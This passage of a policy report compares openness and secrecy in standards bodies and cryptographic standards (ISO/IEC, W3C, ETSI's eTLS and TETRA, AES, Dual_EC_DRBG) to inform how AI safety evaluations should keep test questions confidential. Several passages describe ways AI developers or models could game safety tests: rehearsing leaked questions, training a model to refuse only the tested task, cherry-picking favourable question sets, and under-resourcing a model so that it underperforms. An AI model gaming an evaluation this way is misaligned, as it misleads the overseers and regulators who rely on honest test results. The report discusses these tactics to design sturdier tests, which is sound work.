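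The new rules give a project 36 months to reach approval, and ISO allows one extension of up to a year for an international standard. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. A committee that needs to publish sooner can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only an eight-week vote and a simple majority but expires after at most six years. A new project normally needs experts from at least four or five countries. ISO/IEC can waive this requirement if only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, which may be the case for tests of the most advanced models.

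### How other bodies compare

CEN and CENELEC work much like ISO and IEC, and national bodies sell CEN and CENELEC standards. ETSI admits companies, government agencies and universities directly for a fee. 3GPP is a partnership of seven telecoms standards organisations, including ETSI, and a company takes part by joining one of them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes standards for web pages and browsers.

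| Body | Who can take part | Who can follow the discussion | Who can read the finished document | Who can see the test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National delegations, the experts they appoint, and approved liaisons | Participants; national bodies may consult the public on drafts | Usually anyone who pays | Usually anyone who buys the standard |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national delegations, their experts, and partner organisations | Participants; the public can comment on later drafts through national bodies | Usually anyone who pays | Usually anyone who buys the standard |
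| ETSI | Fee-paying members | Mostly members, though some committees post drafts | Anyone, free | Anyone, free, for many of its test suites |
| 3GPP | Members of its partner organisations | Anyone, since proposals and meeting reports are online | Anyone, free | Anyone, free |
| W3C | Members and invited experts | Usually anyone, but some groups are members-only | Anyone, free | Anyone, free |
| Invitation-only consortia | Companies the founders choose | Members | Varies | Often only members or licensees |

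The last column reflects what these bodies usually test. A phone maker can rehearse every 3GPP test without causing a problem, because a phone that connects correctly in all the tested situations is a good phone. If the makers of an AI model rehearsed a safety test this way, the result would be unreliable. An AI evaluation committee could copy rules about membership and drafts from most of these bodies, but it would have to look elsewhere for a way to keep test questions from the companies it is testing.

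W3C comes closest to a system for mixing public and private information. Under its *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023), information can be public, members-only or restricted mainly to staff. Any organisation can join W3C. A working group's charter can make its proceedings members-only, but the group must still publish information relevant to developing its technical reports. If a confidential comment matters to a decision, staff can publish a version its author has approved for release or, if the author hasn't supplied one, write their own without naming the author. W3C introduced a new edition of the rules in August 2025 and listed no change to confidentiality among the main revisions (W3C, 2025).

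An AI evaluation committee could use the same procedure. If a developer told the staff privately that some test questions had appeared in its training data, the staff could announce that they had replaced 40 questions because of a leak. Outsiders would learn that questions had leaked, but not which developer had the problem or what the questions were.

W3C's members can also vote confidentially, which caused resentment in 2017, when they voted on a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected video. Critics wanted companies to promise not to sue security researchers who looked for flaws in the protection software. The standard passed without such a promise, by 108 votes to 57 with 20 abstentions, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, resigned. W3C published the totals but not each member's vote, so the public could read the standard and much of the argument about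 it but couldn't hold a particular company responsible for the decision.

Industry consortia vary the most. A small group of companies writes the USB specifications, and anyone can download them. The HDMI Forum, which develops the cable standard most televisions use, admits any company that pays but keeps its newer specifications confidential. In 2024, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD reported that the forum had refused to let the company release an open-source driver supporting HDMI 2.1. AMD had read the specification and written working code, but publishing the code would have revealed part of the specification.

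### The case for closed committees

People speak more freely in private. ISO/IEC bars journalists from meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on what others said there. The secretary can record a meeting only if nobody objects, and must destroy the recording once the minutes are approved. These rules let an engineer admit that her company's product fails a proposed test without seeing her admission reported in the news. They would also stop an expert from telling the public which company had argued against fixing a weak safety test, though she could still describe the weakness herself.

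Keeping drafts private stops people from treating unfinished work as settled. A supplier might otherwise build to a number that the committee later changes, or a lobbyist might quote a clause meant only to start a discussion. But 3GPP publicly posts huge numbers of competing proposals, and its members still agree on each generation of mobile networks. Its experience suggests that labelling drafts clearly can prevent much of the confusion.

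National delegations make somebody answerable for each country's position. ISO/IEC expects each national body to consider all the relevant interests in its country before it votes. At the IETF, a large company can pay fifty engineers to join the discussion, while a small country may have none. At ISO, the company's engineers and the small country's expert both have to work through national votes, which count equally. This system only works if national bodies do consult widely. A country with no AI developers and few specialists may have little to base its vote on.

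The most practical argument is that committees need money for staff, editors and meeting rooms, and sales of standards help ISO and IEC provide it. ETSI and W3C rely heavily on membership fees instead, so their standards are free to read, but those who want influence pay more. Fort pointed out that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, don't depend on royalties from standards either. If ISO gave its standards away, it would need other funding, and the funder might want something in return. This argument supports charging for a standard but not keeping it secret, since anyone who can afford to buy a standard can still criticize it.

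### A weaker TLS at ETSI

Companies that lose an argument in one standards body can take their proposal to another, as some did with TLS, the web encryption protocol.

Older versions of TLS let a server use one long-lived secret key to set up many connections. Banks and other large companies gave copies of that key to monitoring equipment in their data centres, which recorded encrypted traffic and decrypted it to look for fraud, intruders and technical faults. But a thief who stole the key could decrypt years of recorded traffic. TLS 1.3 therefore required fresh keys for each connection, a property called forward secrecy. Neither a thief nor a bank's monitoring equipment could then use the server's long-term key to decrypt recorded traffic.

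In September 2016, a representative of the US financial industry asked the IETF's TLS group to keep the older method. Kenny Paterson, a cryptographer, replied no, saying the group was trying to make the internet more secure. In 2017, several engineers proposed that data-centre servers reuse a key that was supposed to be fresh and share it with monitoring equipment. A later version would have required the user's software to agree. Participants at IETF meetings were divided on whether to work on the proposals, and the chairs found no consensus to do so. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018 without them.

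ETSI published its own variant, called eTLS, two months later. It used the reused-key approach, and unmodified browsers could connect to servers that used it. The IETF objected that the name would make people think the variant was a form of TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security in 2019. A public database of security flaws now lists the protocol's lack of forward secrecy as a vulnerability.

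The companies had a real problem, and a published design is easier to check than the improvised methods they might have used instead. ETSI published the result, so critics could read it and warn people. But the companies needed agreement only from ETSI's members, and the IETF couldn't bring its objections into ETSI's process. A buyer who read "international standard" in a product brochure would have had no reason to suspect that another standards body had discussed the idea for two years without accepting it.

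AI developers could do the same with a safety test. If one committee insisted on testing models with their safety filters removed, developers could look for another that tested only the filtered product. Both committees might produce standards that look respectable. A regulator choosing between the standards would need to know what the first committee decided and why, which is much easier to find out if its discussions are public.

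### An invented body of AI developers

Suppose five AI developers set up a standards body called the Club. This example is invented, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a real body. New members need an invitation, and only members see the drafts. The Club publishes its finished test method for free but keeps the test questions secret.

The rules below don't forbid this. Anyone can write a standard and persuade others to use it. The law matters when the Club wants more than that, such as recognition by a foreign government or protection in a lawsuit.

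### Trade law

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade discourages countries from using unusual product rules to keep out imports. If a relevant international standard exists, a government must generally base its rules on it, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's aims. A rule that follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Both provisions depend on which documents count as international standards.

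In 2000, the WTO Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade adopted six principles for developing international standards. ISO and IEC list these principles at the start of their rulebook. Under the transparency principle, interested people in all WTO countries should be able to find out about the work and comment in time to affect it. Under the openness principle, the relevant bodies of every WTO country can join without discrimination. The other principles are impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence with other standards, and attention to the needs of developing countries.

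If a body chooses its own members, WTO law may not treat its standards as international. In a dispute about tuna, Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" label on a definition agreed by a group of fishing nations. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this part of Mexico's case because the group wasn't open enough for its definition to count as an international standard. New countries could join only if the existing members agreed unanimously to invite them, and Mexico hadn't shown that the invitation was a formality.

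The Club would fail for the same reason. A government could still require the Club's test, but it would have to defend the rule without the presumption, and other governments would have no duty to use the test. The Club would have a much better case if it let relevant bodies from every WTO country join and comment on the method. The secret questions would be less of a problem if the standard covered only the method and independent laboratories chose the questions.

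The agreement's security provisions protect governments. National security is a legitimate aim for a technical regulation, and no country has to disclose information if it considers that doing so would harm its essential security interests. A government could therefore withhold a classified test, but the Club couldn't use these provisions to turn a private document into an international standard. The agreement also covers goods, so it is doubtful that it applies to a chatbot running on a distant server. The WTO's separate agreement on services also gives weight to international standards, but only those of organisations open to all WTO countries.

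### What US agencies look for

Under a 1995 US law, federal agencies must use standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies instead of inventing their own, unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. The White House budget office explains how in Circular A-119, which it revised in 2016. A body qualifies if it has five features:

- Interested people can take part on fair terms, and can find out how the process works.
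- Participants come from a broad range of interests, and no single interest dominates.
- The body follows written procedures, gives adequate notice and hears all sides.
- It has an impartial way of handling appeals.
- It seeks general agreement and considers objections fairly.

The Club clearly fails on the first two. It could write good procedures and set up an independent appeals panel, but five developers would still be judging tests of their own products, with no insurers, hospitals or biosecurity specialists taking part.

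An agency could still use the Club's method, because the circular expresses a preference and allows agencies to use other private standards when they suit the purpose better. But if an outside group later persuaded an open body to write a rival test, the agency would have a reason to switch. Keeping the questions secret is also a problem, because an agency can incorporate an outside document into a federal regulation by reference only if the document is reasonably available to the people it affects. Here those people are AI developers, who shouldn't see the questions.

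### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree on a standard can use it to keep others out. In 1980, the US National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Anyone who paid could join the association, so steel-pipe makers recruited 230 people to join and attend its annual meeting. The organisers told them where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel company Allied Tube couldn't escape antitrust liability by claiming it was only trying to influence legislation.

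US law normally lets a successful antitrust plaintiff collect three times its losses. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 limits this to the actual losses if a standards organisation notifies the government within 90 days of starting the work. Courts must also weigh the benefits of the organisation's standards work against the harm to competition, instead of condemning the work automatically. The protection doesn't extend to price-fixing or dividing up markets.

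To qualify, an organisation needs the five features that Circular A-119 lists, so the Club would be excluded. The act also excludes the companies and people who take part in a standards organisation, even a fully open one. If the Club reformed, its liability might fall, but its five founders would have no more protection under this act than the steel makers had.

The Club's members could instead use the older law on joint research ventures that the 2004 act extended, which does protect participants. Many industry consortia have registered under it. The Club could argue that developing and trying out tests is joint research, but an agreement to keep any model that fails the test off the market would be harder to describe that way. Such an agreement might be excellent for safety, and a court could consider its benefits, but a small developer shut out of the market would ask why its rivals had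 written the test in private.

### US export rules

The US Commerce Department restricts exports of some technology, including certain information about dangerous pathogens and about software for breaking into computers. If an American employee shows controlled information to a foreign colleague in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's country.

These rules don't normally apply to unclassified information that is already published. A document that anyone can buy counts as published, so an ISO standard qualifies but a members-only draft doesn't. Most drafts about AI testing would contain nothing that needs a licence for most countries, but the Club would have to check, and need to know the nationality of everyone at its meetings.

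When the Commerce Department restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, American companies weren't sure what they could say in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. The department issued a rule in June 2020 allowing them to share certain technology for standards work, and broadened it in September 2022. The first version relied on Circular A-119's concept of a voluntary consensus body. The second replaced that condition with a test of whether participants intended to publish the resulting standard.

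The Club could probably rely on that second approach for much of its method, which it plans to publish, but it would have a weaker case for its questions, which it plans to keep secret. The exemption for published information does not help with a dangerous laboratory protocol, because publishing the protocol would remove the legal restriction but create the danger the restriction was meant to prevent. For this material, the Club would have to screen its participants and perhaps apply for licences.

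### European law

Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write the standards that give products a legal presumption of compliance with European law. The Club could offer them its text, but their members would be free to change it. Regulation 1025/2012 allows a lesser form of recognition for other bodies' information technology specifications. The Commission can approve a specification for use in public purchasing if a non-profit organisation developed it through an open, consensus-based process and kept a record of its technical discussions. The Commission has approved several IETF specifications this way, including IPv6, which defines internet addresses. The Club's specifications would not qualify because its membership is by invitation only.

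A harmonised standard, written at the Commission's request to support a law, also has to be available to the public in some form. Two campaigning organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four such standards, mostly about toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the organisations that sell them. In March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed those commercial interests. The court didn't decide whether copyright could protect the standards. ISO and IEC, whose texts make up a large share of European standards, brought a case against the Commission in December 2024 over the release of standards containing their work.

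The ruling wouldn't automatically make a restricted annex about dangerous capabilities public. The EU's rules on access to documents have separate exceptions for commercial interests and public security, and a strong public interest in disclosure can override only the commercial one. The Commission could therefore refuse on security grounds to release an annex with instructions that could help someone make a pathogen, but it would have to rely on the weaker commercial exception if the annex contained only a developer's embarrassing test scores.

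In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich at the checkpoint because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. The EU had listed the forbidden items in an annex that it kept secret for security reasons. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that an unpublished annex couldn't impose obligations on individuals, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

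A restricted annex to an AI standard could have the same defect if it contained rules that developers had to follow. Secret test questions are easier to defend than secret rules. A driving examiner doesn't announce the route in advance, but the learner can read the rules of the road and the criteria for failing. An AI standard could likewise publish what a model must not help people do, how evaluators will measure whether it does, and what score counts as a failure, while letting a laboratory choose the questions and keep them secret.

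## What secret and public cryptographic standards show

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have recommended designing systems for secret messages so that the method is safe to publish and only a small part has to stay secret. Standards bodies haven't always followed this advice. Some designed ciphers (methods of scrambling messages) in private, and others did so in public. Anyone who has a cipher's description can estimate how much work it takes to break, so researchers can compare the ciphers produced each way.

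### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. The second was that a cipher shouldn't need to be kept secret, and should still protect its users if the enemy obtained it. That protection should come from a key, a short piece of secret information that the sender and receiver share.

Suppose an army teaches a thousand radio operators a secret cipher that has no key. If the enemy captures one operator, the army has to invent another cipher and retrain the other 999. If the cipher has a key, the army only has to send out a new key.

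A modern key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. If a cipher is well designed, attackers can do little better than try every key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly one trillion 40-bit keys, but no foreseeable computer could try all of the 128-bit keys, which number about 3 × 10^38.

Engineers often shorten Kerckhoffs's principle to "publish the method and keep only the key secret". Kerckhoffs required only that a cipher stay secure if its method leaked, so a secret cipher can meet his requirement. But its designers may be wrong to think it would stay secure, and publication gives other people a chance to find the mistake.

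### GPRS

GPRS gave many mobile phones their first internet connection in the early 2000s. In 1998, a group of experts at ETSI privately designed the first GPRS cipher, GEA-1. Six organisations spent 429 working days on it. ETSI published a report on the process but not the cipher. The designers had to make GEA-1 as strong as possible while keeping it generally exportable, when European countries restricted exports of strong encryption. The evaluators, who also worked in private, judged that it gave adequate protection for its intended use.

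GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, but Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021), in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, obtained its description from an anonymous source and found that it gave only 40 bits of security. That makes it about 17 million times easier to break than its key length suggests. To see whether this could be an accident, they randomly changed parts of the design a million times, and none of the variants came close to losing as much strength. They concluded that export rules were the likely reason. ETSI's requirements didn't specify an exact limit, but a French decree from the same year as the requirements relaxed some controls on ciphers that took no more than 2^40 attempts to break.

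ETSI designed a second secret cipher, GEA-2, about a year later, when export rules had eased. Beierle and colleagues found no deliberate weakness in it, but they could break it with roughly 500,000 times less work than trying every key. Their attack needs a lot of known data and would have taken about four months on their equipment.

Removing a bad cipher also takes a long time. ETSI banned GEA-1 from phones in 2013, yet all six phones the researchers tested, released between 2016 and 2018, still supported it. This put customers at some risk even if their network used a better cipher. The industry added a check for GEA-1 to its certification tests in January 2021, and ETSI decided that future phones shouldn't support GEA-2 either, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2021). By then, most of the harm from GEA-1 had probably been done. In the early 2000s, few websites used encryption of their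 own, so an eavesdropper who broke GEA-1 could read almost everything.

### TETRA

Police forces, ambulance services and pipeline operators use a radio standard called TETRA. ETSI wrote it in the 1990s and published most of it, but gave the ciphers only to approved manufacturers and others who signed confidentiality agreements. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they extracted three of the four original ciphers from a common Motorola radio and its software.

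One of the ciphers, TEA1, shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. A single graphics card tried all the 32-bit keys in 52 seconds. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 400 million years.

The researchers call this a backdoor. ETSI rejects the word. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, it told the journalist Kim Zetter that it had weakened TEA1 because it couldn't otherwise have exported the cipher outside Europe. This is plausible, given what happened with GEA-1. But a pipeline operator who bought radios with 80-bit keys had no way of knowing that ETSI had weakened the cipher.

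Secrecy also did more to keep honest researchers away than to protect the ciphers. A team at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the same weakness, but didn't intend to publish it. Meijer and colleagues think hostile governments probably also had the description, but offer no direct evidence.

Another of the most serious flaws affected all the ciphers. Anyone could have found it in the public part of the standard, but nobody reported it for more than twenty years. The researchers speculate that the secrecy of the ciphers discouraged people from studying TETRA. If they are right, a restricted annex can reduce scrutiny of the public text around it, because reviewers may not want to spend weeks on a test they can only partly see.

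By the time the researchers published their findings, ETSI had already designed three replacement ciphers and kept those secret too. Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reports that some of ETSI's own members criticised this. In October 2023, the committee responsible for TETRA agreed by full consensus to publish all seven ciphers. ETSI (2023) explained that secret ciphers had been common practice in the early 1990s, and that public scrutiny can uncover flaws before a cipher is in wide use.

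Some intelligence agencies and special forces add another layer of encryption to their TETRA radios. In 2025, that layer's design was still proprietary and covered by confidentiality agreements, according to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* reports that the same Dutch researchers found one version that used AES, a respected public cipher, but cut its strength from 128 bits to 56. Publishing AES did not protect users from a secret decision about how to use it. Similarly, an AI laboratory could follow a public test method but secretly give the model too little time to perform at its best.

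### The AES competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the opposite approach when it needed a new cipher for the government. Its 1977 standard, DES, had a 56-bit key that was becoming too short. In September 1997, NIST invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The call asked for a publicly disclosed cipher that everyone could use royalty-free, according to *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference* (1999).

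Nextgov's *NIST names finalists in AES development* (1999) reported that NIST accepted 15 candidates from 12 countries. Anybody could then attack them, and rival designers had a reason to try because breaking a competitor's cipher improved their own chances. At the first conference, in August 1998, cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry soon after its presentation. In the following months, researchers published attacks on several others.

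In August 1999, NIST reduced the field to five finalists, including entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories, and asked for a second round of comments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, compared how the finalists would perform in hardware. NIST published the agency's report in May 2000, according to NIST's timeline. In October, NIST chose Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and published its reasons. After another comment period, it issued the standard in late 2001.

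AES has held up well. The best general attack on its 128-bit version, published in 2011, still takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is far too much to be practical. The US government approved AES for classified information in 2003, although the cipher's designers were foreign and the country's enemies could read every detail of it.

The competition may also explain why people found flaws in the AES candidates within months but took more than twenty years to find KeyTrap. The documents were public in both cases, but the AES contest rewarded people for breaking the candidates. A committee writing a laboratory test for AI could hold a similar contest with the yeast experiment from the first section. Teams would propose rival methods and try to train models that cheat on one another's tests. The committee could then use the winning method with hazardous tasks that it keeps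 secret.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make keys from random numbers. If an attacker can predict those numbers, even a perfect cipher offers no protection. In the mid-2000s, the NSA designed a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO adopted it in November 2005, before NIST did. NIST followed in June 2006.

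The standard was public, but it included two constants, *P* and *Q*, with no explanation of how the NSA had chosen them. Both are points on an elliptic curve, where points can be added together, and *P* = *dQ* for some number *d*. Anyone who knows *d* can use a little of the generator's output to predict the rest. Outsiders can't feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*, but the designer could have picked *d* first, worked out the constants from it, and kept *d* as a secret key.

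Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in a conference talk in August 2007. They didn't claim that the NSA knew *d*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) notes that there was little reason to choose the generator anyway, since it was slower than the alternatives and its output was less random. But NIST kept it in the standard for another six years. In September 2013, newspapers used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and the following April it dropped the generator from a draft revision.

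Openness helped here. Shumow and Ferguson warned about the standard about a year after NIST published it, whereas outsiders waited 23 years for a full analysis of GEA-1. But NIST didn't have to give them a satisfactory answer. Under Resnick's account of rough consensus at the IETF, an objection like theirs would have blocked approval until someone addressed it.

The public also missed a suspicious change. The 2006 version had a feature that made the possible backdoor hard to use in some circumstances. NIST changed the relevant step in March 2007. The cryptographer Tanja Lange noticed the difference in January 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. Two other researchers had already recognised that the step was important but hadn't realised that it was added later. Outsiders would find such changes more easily if standards bodies published a list of changes and the reasons for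 them.

In 2012, unknown intruders exploited the design by replacing the constant *Q* in the software of firewalls made by Juniper Networks, a US company. Juniper discovered the unauthorised code three years later. As with the wiretapping software in Greece, the intruders could adapt something that was already there.

NIST responded to the scandal by reviewing how it writes cryptographic standards. It asked for public comments in 2014 and 2015, and its advisory committee brought in a panel of outside experts, according to NIST. The committee recommended that NIST be free to take the NSA's advice but also able to judge and reject it. NIST's *Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (IR 7977, 2016) sets out how the institute chooses algorithms and deals with comments. NIST promised to review the document at least every five years, though its website still listed only the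 2016 version in August 2025.

Explaining how a constant was chosen doesn't entirely rule out sabotage. Designers often calculate constants from something familiar, such as the digits of pi, to show that they haven't picked them for a hidden purpose. But there are many familiar numbers and many ways to use them. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) studies how the public's rules for accepting a curve affect the difficulty of sabotage. Suppose one curve in a million has a weakness known only to the designer. If there are ten million natural-looking ways to generate a curve, the designer can expect to find about ten that produce a weak one, and can publish one of them with an innocent explanation.

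An AI developer could try a thousand reasonable-looking sets of test questions and submit the one on which its model looks safest. Each question might be fair, but the result would be misleading. A committee can prevent this by fixing the selection procedure in advance and having someone other than the developer draw the questions, as the IETF does with the lottery for its nominating committee.

### Simon and Speck

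In 2013, the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for cheap devices with little computing power. It proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard in 2015. Anyone could study the ciphers, but the committee deciding on them met in private, as ISO/IEC committees do. Outsiders know about the debate largely from later accounts by participants, including Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, and Atul Luykx.

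The proposal came soon after the Dual_EC_DRBG scandal, which Ashur and Luykx describe at the start of their account. Delegates asked the NSA to justify its design. According to Tech Monitor, critics claimed that the agency refused to answer questions about part of Simon's key schedule, the procedure that spreads the key across the cipher's steps. "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you," Ashur said, as quoted by East Carolina University.

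Neal Ziring, a technical director at the NSA, replied that both ciphers were secure and efficient, and that the agency had analysed them for several years and academics had examined them since 2014. Nobody had published a successful attack on a full version of either. The committee still rejected them in April 2018, after about three and a half years of discussion.

A few years of public study can't rule out that the NSA knows an attack academics don't and chose a cipher design that is weak against it. The designer's identity and reasons can therefore still matter when a cipher is public and has no known break, although the NSA could argue that they shouldn't.

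The history of DES supports both arguments. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for some of its number tables secret, and critics suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, academics discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and found that the DES tables resisted it unusually well. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known about the attack. The unexplained choices had made DES stronger. But the episode also showed that insiders had been about fifteen years ahead of academic researchers, a gap the ISO delegates had reason to fear.

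The rejection applied to only one standard. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that in November 2018 ISO published two others that use Simon and Speck in radio-frequency tags, the small chips that shops and warehouses attach to goods. A different ISO/IEC subcommittee was responsible for these, and ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. Neither subcommittee met in public, so an outsider can't easily find out how the second dealt with the first's objections.

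A government that proposes a test for AI systems could face the same questions if it chose a task for classified reasons. Reviewers with security clearance could check those reasons, or the committee could ask independent specialists to design a different task.

### Does secrecy make standards worse?

These cases don't show how often secret ciphers fail. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that doesn't, and the public never sees a cipher that stays secret. Some secret designs were good. For example, a few outside experts reviewed the NSA's Skipjack cipher while it was classified, and after the agency released it in 1998, it turned out to have no comparable weakness.

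TETRA offers a slightly fairer sample because ETSI released the whole set, so nobody picked the seven ciphers individually for being broken. However, ETSI released them only after researchers had broken TEA1, and all seven came from the same organisation. Alich, Askeland and colleagues (2024) describe three of the seven as obviously weakened. They studied TEA3 first partly because it wasn't one of those three, and found an odd structure that at first glance hinted at a deliberate weakness.

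Export rules complicate the comparison too, because they also weakened public standards. In the 1990s, the protocol that preceded TLS included 40-bit options for foreign customers. Its specification labelled them "export", so anyone could see that they were weaker, and a French researcher broke one in 1995 to show how weak it was. Export rules explain the short keys in both the public and the secret standards, but TETRA's customers didn't know about theirs because the standard was secret. Although the weakness in the public protocol was known, many websites still accepted the export options in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

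Public standards can also contain serious accidental flaws. The first encryption method for Wi-Fi appeared in a published standard in 1997. Academics showed how to break it in 2001, after manufacturers had built it into many devices. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's later contest for encryption that quantum computers couldn't break, survived five years of public examination. In 2022, two researchers broke it with an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet made it a standard.

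The contest's successful candidates included ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which NIST published as standards in 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind them, found by an internal version of its Claude model. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that, at the sizes people use, the attack needs far more computation than existing attacks, which are already impractical. CIRG, a group of 21 independent cryptographers according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, is concerned that longer keys would add less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

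Anthropic had shared the work privately with several of them two weeks earlier. They could check it because the standards and the underlying mathematics were public. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the company had also disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in July. AI models may soon examine public standards more thoroughly than volunteers have, which would make publication more useful for finding mistakes. Attackers will have these models too, so a standards body also needs a quick way to replace a broken design.

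The strongest evidence against secret ciphers is therefore that secrecy let ETSI sell a deliberate compromise to people who didn't know about it, and that it delayed independent checks by decades. The evidence that publication alone produces a sound standard is much weaker, because AES had not only a published design but also skilled people with a reason to attack it and an organisation prepared to reject candidates.

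### Are test questions more like a key or a cipher?

Kerckhoffs's principle seems to suggest that an AI evaluation standard should publish its method and keep the questions secret, like a key. The comparison partly holds, because fewer people need the questions than the method, and a laboratory can replace the questions without rewriting the standard. But test material also resembles a cipher in some ways, and dangerous material poses a problem that neither keys nor ciphers do.

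| | Cipher key | Cipher | Harmless test questions | Dangerous test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Sender and receiver | Every device that uses it | The testers | Vetted testers, and sometimes the developer |
| Time to replace it | Seconds | Years | Weeks or months | Months, and a leak can't be undone |
| Need for expert review | None, if it is random | High | High | High |
| Does normal use reveal it? | No | Often, through the devices | Yes, to whoever runs the model | Yes, to whoever runs the model |
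| Harm from a leak after retirement | Exposes old messages | Little, if it is well designed | Little | May last for years |

A computer can generate a good key at random, and nobody has to check whether the key is fair or correct. Test questions do need checking, because a question about cell cultures, for example, may have the wrong answer or depend on a technique that only one laboratory uses. If the committee keeps all its questions secret, outsiders can't find these mistakes. It could publish a random sample and retire those questions, so that outsiders can judge the quality of the rest. They could still miss rare mistakes. If 2% of the questions are faulty, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no faulty ones.

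Test questions also become less secret with use. People can encrypt many messages with one key without revealing it, but a model has to read a question to answer it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 questions and draws 100 at random for each test. A developer that records them all will have seen about 23% of the collection on average after five tests, and about 40% after ten. The laboratory would have to keep writing new questions or test the model on equipment that the developer can't monitor.

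New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. One random 128-bit key protects a message as well as another, but a model could fail in March and pass in June because the June questions were easier. The laboratory needs a way to compare the difficulty of the two sets, such as giving both to the same reference models.

A dangerous laboratory protocol cannot be treated like a cryptographic key. If the protocol leaks, a laboratory can replace it in the test and make the scores trustworthy again, but an attacker can still follow the old one. Publishing it like a cipher would be no better, because outsiders would have nothing to repair. The committee therefore has to keep as little of this material as possible and protect it for as long as it is dangerous.

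Kerckhoffs's requirement is still a useful check on the rest of the standard. The committee can assume that a developer has read everything except the questions in the next test, and ask whether a pass would still mean something. If the public method revealed that every test involved moving a culture between flasks, a developer could train its model to refuse only that task. To prevent this, the committee could publish a wide range of laboratory skills and draw tasks from all of them. A developer preparing for the full range would then have to make its model refuse tasks throughout it, which is the behavior the test is meant to check.

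## Public rules with confidential test details: smartcards, nuclear security and DNA screening

Bank cards, nuclear power plants and companies that make DNA to order need protection from skilled attackers, and the people who test that protection need to know how an attack might work. In each field, the general requirements are public, but only approved people can see some of the details. The system for smartcards, such as bank cards, is the most developed, with a public scoring method and a restricted catalogue of attacks.

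### How a smartcard gets its certificate

A smartcard is a bank card, passport or similar item with a chip that stores secret keys. A thief can spend months attacking a stolen card in private, so the chip has to protect its keys even from the person holding it.

Laboratories test these chips under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016) describes the roles involved. The developer describes the security it claims for the product and sends design documents and samples to a laboratory. The laboratory looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and reports to a certification body, which issues a certificate if it is satisfied with the work. In France, the certification body is part of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. The certification body's check is important because the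 developer pays the laboratory, which therefore has a reason to keep its client happy.

The EU calls its version of this scheme EUCC. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the scoring rules in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which anyone can download for free. "Attack potential" means the total effort an attack takes. National certification authorities endorsed this text in March 2025, and the document's web page, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final version dated 16 December 2025.

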